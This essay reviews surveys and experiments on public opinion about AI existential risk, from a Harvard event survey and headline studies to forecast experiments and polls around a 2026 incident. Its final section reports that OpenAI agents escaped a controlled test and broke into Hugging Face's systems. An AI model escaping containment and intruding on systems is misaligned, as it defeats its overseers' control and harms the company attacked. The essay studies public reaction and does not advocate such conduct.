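People who read a short text online may not give it much thought. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard spent about an hour on the argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

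Kestin and Soares surveyed audience members before and after a public event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who completed both surveys. After the event, 29 of them chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

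| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

A rise of 12 points would result if 60% of a group moved up one range in the middle of the scale, where each range covers 20 points. So the newcomers who changed their minds mostly made a small shift, and few can have gone from being unworried to being certain of doom.

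The experts' initial estimates were no higher than the others', so they had at least as much room to raise them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments Kestin raised, for example that language models may understand human goals unusually well because they learn from human writing. Another possible explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments. Only two experts changed their estimates, which is too few to choose between these explanations.

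The survey had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend. Their estimates were already about twice the average in the AI Impacts polls, though the questions differed. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys and another 40 completed only the first. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the rise would look bigger than it was. Although the survey was anonymous, some of those who stayed may also have felt they ought to be more worried after an hour with an author arguing that AI could kill everyone.

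The familiarity groups also have a problem, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk. People who felt they had learned a lot from it might have underrated how familiar they were before.

Attendees also heard counterarguments, but their estimates still rose, unlike those in AI Impacts' first poll. Soares was there to answer the objections, whereas AI Impacts printed them with no reply. Objections may keep estimates from rising only when they go unanswered. This is only a guess, because the two audiences had so little in common, but it would be easy to test by adding a reply to half of the printed objections.

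The surveys included questions about confidence, which also rose, and about whether AI risk should be a global priority, but none about intelligence or growth. A newcomer who moved up may have accepted that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, or may just have concluded that a serious person was worried.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments tested headlines with short introductions rather than full arguments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York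 Times* so that the style was the same across topics.

People who saw the headlines about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who saw none. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it was 0.31 points, or about 3%. This last difference was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction was important because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to be confirmed by chance even if all were false.

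The experiments' main purpose was to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. The third, larger experiment found no such effect. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, accepts this as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It adds that talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention, which no survey of readers can rule out.

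Hoes and Gilardi came closer than most researchers to measuring a belief about what AI can do, but their capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could easily cause a catastrophe but never will has no good answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Even a question about capability alone wouldn't measure beliefs about intelligence, since a person might give a high rating because they imagine a stupid system in charge of nuclear weapons.

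The headlines had a small effect. They reported that others feared AI but didn't explain why a capable system might have bad goals, so the result can't show how persuasive the alignment argument is.

### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

If people are calm because they think superhuman AI is far off, an earlier date should alarm them. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested a version of this in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth group saw no date.

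According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), people who read forecasts that AI would take jobs sooner were generally no more concerned about job losses than people who read later dates. They were also no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned than a fourth group that read none, but they supported the same policies.

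The sample was large enough to make this informative. With about 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang could reliably have detected a difference between any two groups as small as about d = 0.16, which is below what researchers usually call a small effect.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, unexpectedly, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than a forecast for 2026. The result could also be a fluke, because the three groups may be too similar to tell apart even though only one showed a statistically significant effect.

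The public may also have heard such dates before. In 2023, the median American in the Sentience Institute's survey expected human-level AI in five years. A forecast of 2030 would not have surprised someone who already believed that, and a forecast of 2060 would have mildly reassured them.

The experiment bears on alignment only indirectly, because a perfectly obedient AI with no goals of its own could still take people's jobs. Someone who fully believed the 2026 forecast might have started looking for a new career without considering whether anyone could switch the system off. The date matters to the alignment argument because it determines how long engineers have to find and correct a system's bad goals, but Menon and Zhang didn't ask about that.

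### Did the forecasts change what people expected?

Menon and Zhang asked people when they thought their own jobs and other people's would be automated, so their study is one of the few to measure a belief about the speed of AI as well as the reaction to it. The forecasts barely changed that belief, which affects what the rest of the experiment can show.

Psychologists call a belief that carries the effect of a message a mediator. Suppose a text about AI progress makes readers 5 points more worried on a 100-point scale than a control text does. It also makes them expect faster progress, by half a point on a seven-point scale. Call this change a. Now suppose that each extra point of expected progress makes a person 4 points more worried, and call this b. The part of the effect that works through expectations is

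a × b = 0.5 × 4 = 2 points

The other 3 points must have come from something else, such as the text's alarming tone.

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading a date in a short text barely changed people's expectations of AI progress. Such a small change would have little effect on worry even if expectations strongly influence it, so the results can't show whether people who came to expect fast progress would worry more.

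Measuring b is harder, because anxiety may itself lead people to expect fast progress. The safest method is to change the belief in a randomly chosen group, by giving them a text that explains how quickly AI is improving and doesn't mention danger.

No published experiment seems to have done this with scaling laws or time horizons. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) name exponential growth bias as one reason warnings about extinction haven't mobilized the public. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A message test can show that people respond better to one message than another, but to attribute the difference to exponential growth bias, researchers would also have to measure how fast each person expects AI to improve. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations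 that want to influence public opinion on AI, so they had a practical reason to care more about which message works than about why.

Such an experiment might fail at the first step, since explaining exponential growth didn't help the people in Wagenaar and Sagaria's study. If AI is like COVID-19 in this respect, a short list of time horizons might teach people more than the steep curves that usually accompany arguments about AI progress.

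Two registered experiments may help answer this question. *Anticipating AI* (2026), by Fossett and three colleagues, is a trial of how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. They planned to finish by the end of September 2026 and have kept the design secret so that participants don't find out about it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) showed people one of three videos in June 2026. The main outcomes listed include expectations about jobs and income, support for regulating AI, and whether participants sign up to learn new skills, but not fear of losing control of AI.

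### Opinion before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from a controlled test, and neither company knew at first. The incident was a fairly direct counterexample to the belief that AI only does what people tell it to, and it could have persuaded people whom arguments had not convinced.

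To find out whether it did, we need two polls that asked the same question, one shortly before the disclosure and one shortly after. Quinnipiac University has the best pair. In mid-March, 55% of the 1,397 adults it surveyed by phone expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result from late September. The other repeated questions come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

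| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

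Quinnipiac's figures show no sign that the break-in turned people against AI. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if the September poll was about as large, the change between them has a margin of about 4.7 points. The polls could have missed a small rise or fall, but probably not a large one. In the year before, without any such incident, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good had risen by 11 points, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

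However, a question about daily life may be the wrong one to ask. A person could be alarmed that AI agents attacked a company and still not expect to be harmed by asking a chatbot for recipes.

We can learn less from the other two comparisons. Reuters/Ipsos collected both of its figures in the table after the disclosure, and the three-point rise between them is within the margin of error. YouGov's earlier figures are from 2023, so liberals could have become more worried at any time in the three years since.

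In between, YouGov had asked Americans as a whole several times how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), 43% that November (YouGov), 37% in March 2025 and 43% again that June (YouGov, 2025). Concern can evidently move by several points and back again without a break-in. The question is also ambiguous, because people may be concerned about extinction either because they think it likely or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is.

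Liberals and conservatives could read about the same break-in, but by September only liberals were more concerned than in 2023. Some of the gap between the two groups seems to be older than the incident. In a YouGov survey published before it, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race (YouGov), though that question wasn't only about AI, and Democrats and liberals don't fully overlap. After the incident, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People may be learning from their party how worried to be. For example, President Trump had rejected a ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September.

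Several other September polls look dramatic but have no comparable earlier result. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The 30-point gap between this and YouGov's 43% from June 2025 isn't evidence of a rise, because many people who think AI *could potentially threaten* survival don't think it *will* end the human race. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total of 63% isn't comparable with the 27% of voters who told Jain's pollsters before the incident that extinction was likely, because a moderate risk can be well below an even chance.

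Questions about the pace of AI have the same problem. In May, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% thought so in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center. The break-in is very unlikely to have made people more relaxed about the pace of AI, and the two pollsters' methods differ enough to account for the gap.

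Publication dates can mislead too. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Pew did the survey on 22–28 June, so the rise can't be a reaction to the disclosure, even though the results were published about a month after it, on 18 August.

Even perfectly matched polls from before and after the break-in couldn't isolate its effect, because other events also preceded the September polls. A researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. If concern did rise in September, people may have been responding to these warnings rather than to the agents.

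After all this, 52% of Americans still told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Most people in a mid-September CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so many of the 52% probably fear both. But the Quinnipiac ranking resembles the one in the AI Impacts polls, where arguments about human failings worked better than arguments about machines with their own goals.

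A third round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's AI survey might still allow a better comparison. The center asked a panel recruited by random sampling the same questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second round was ending just as the news came out, so nearly all of it can serve as a baseline. A pollster could also repeat Eom and colleagues' October 2025 question about whether generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. The answers would help show whether the break-in changed what people believe about AI as well as how they feel about it.
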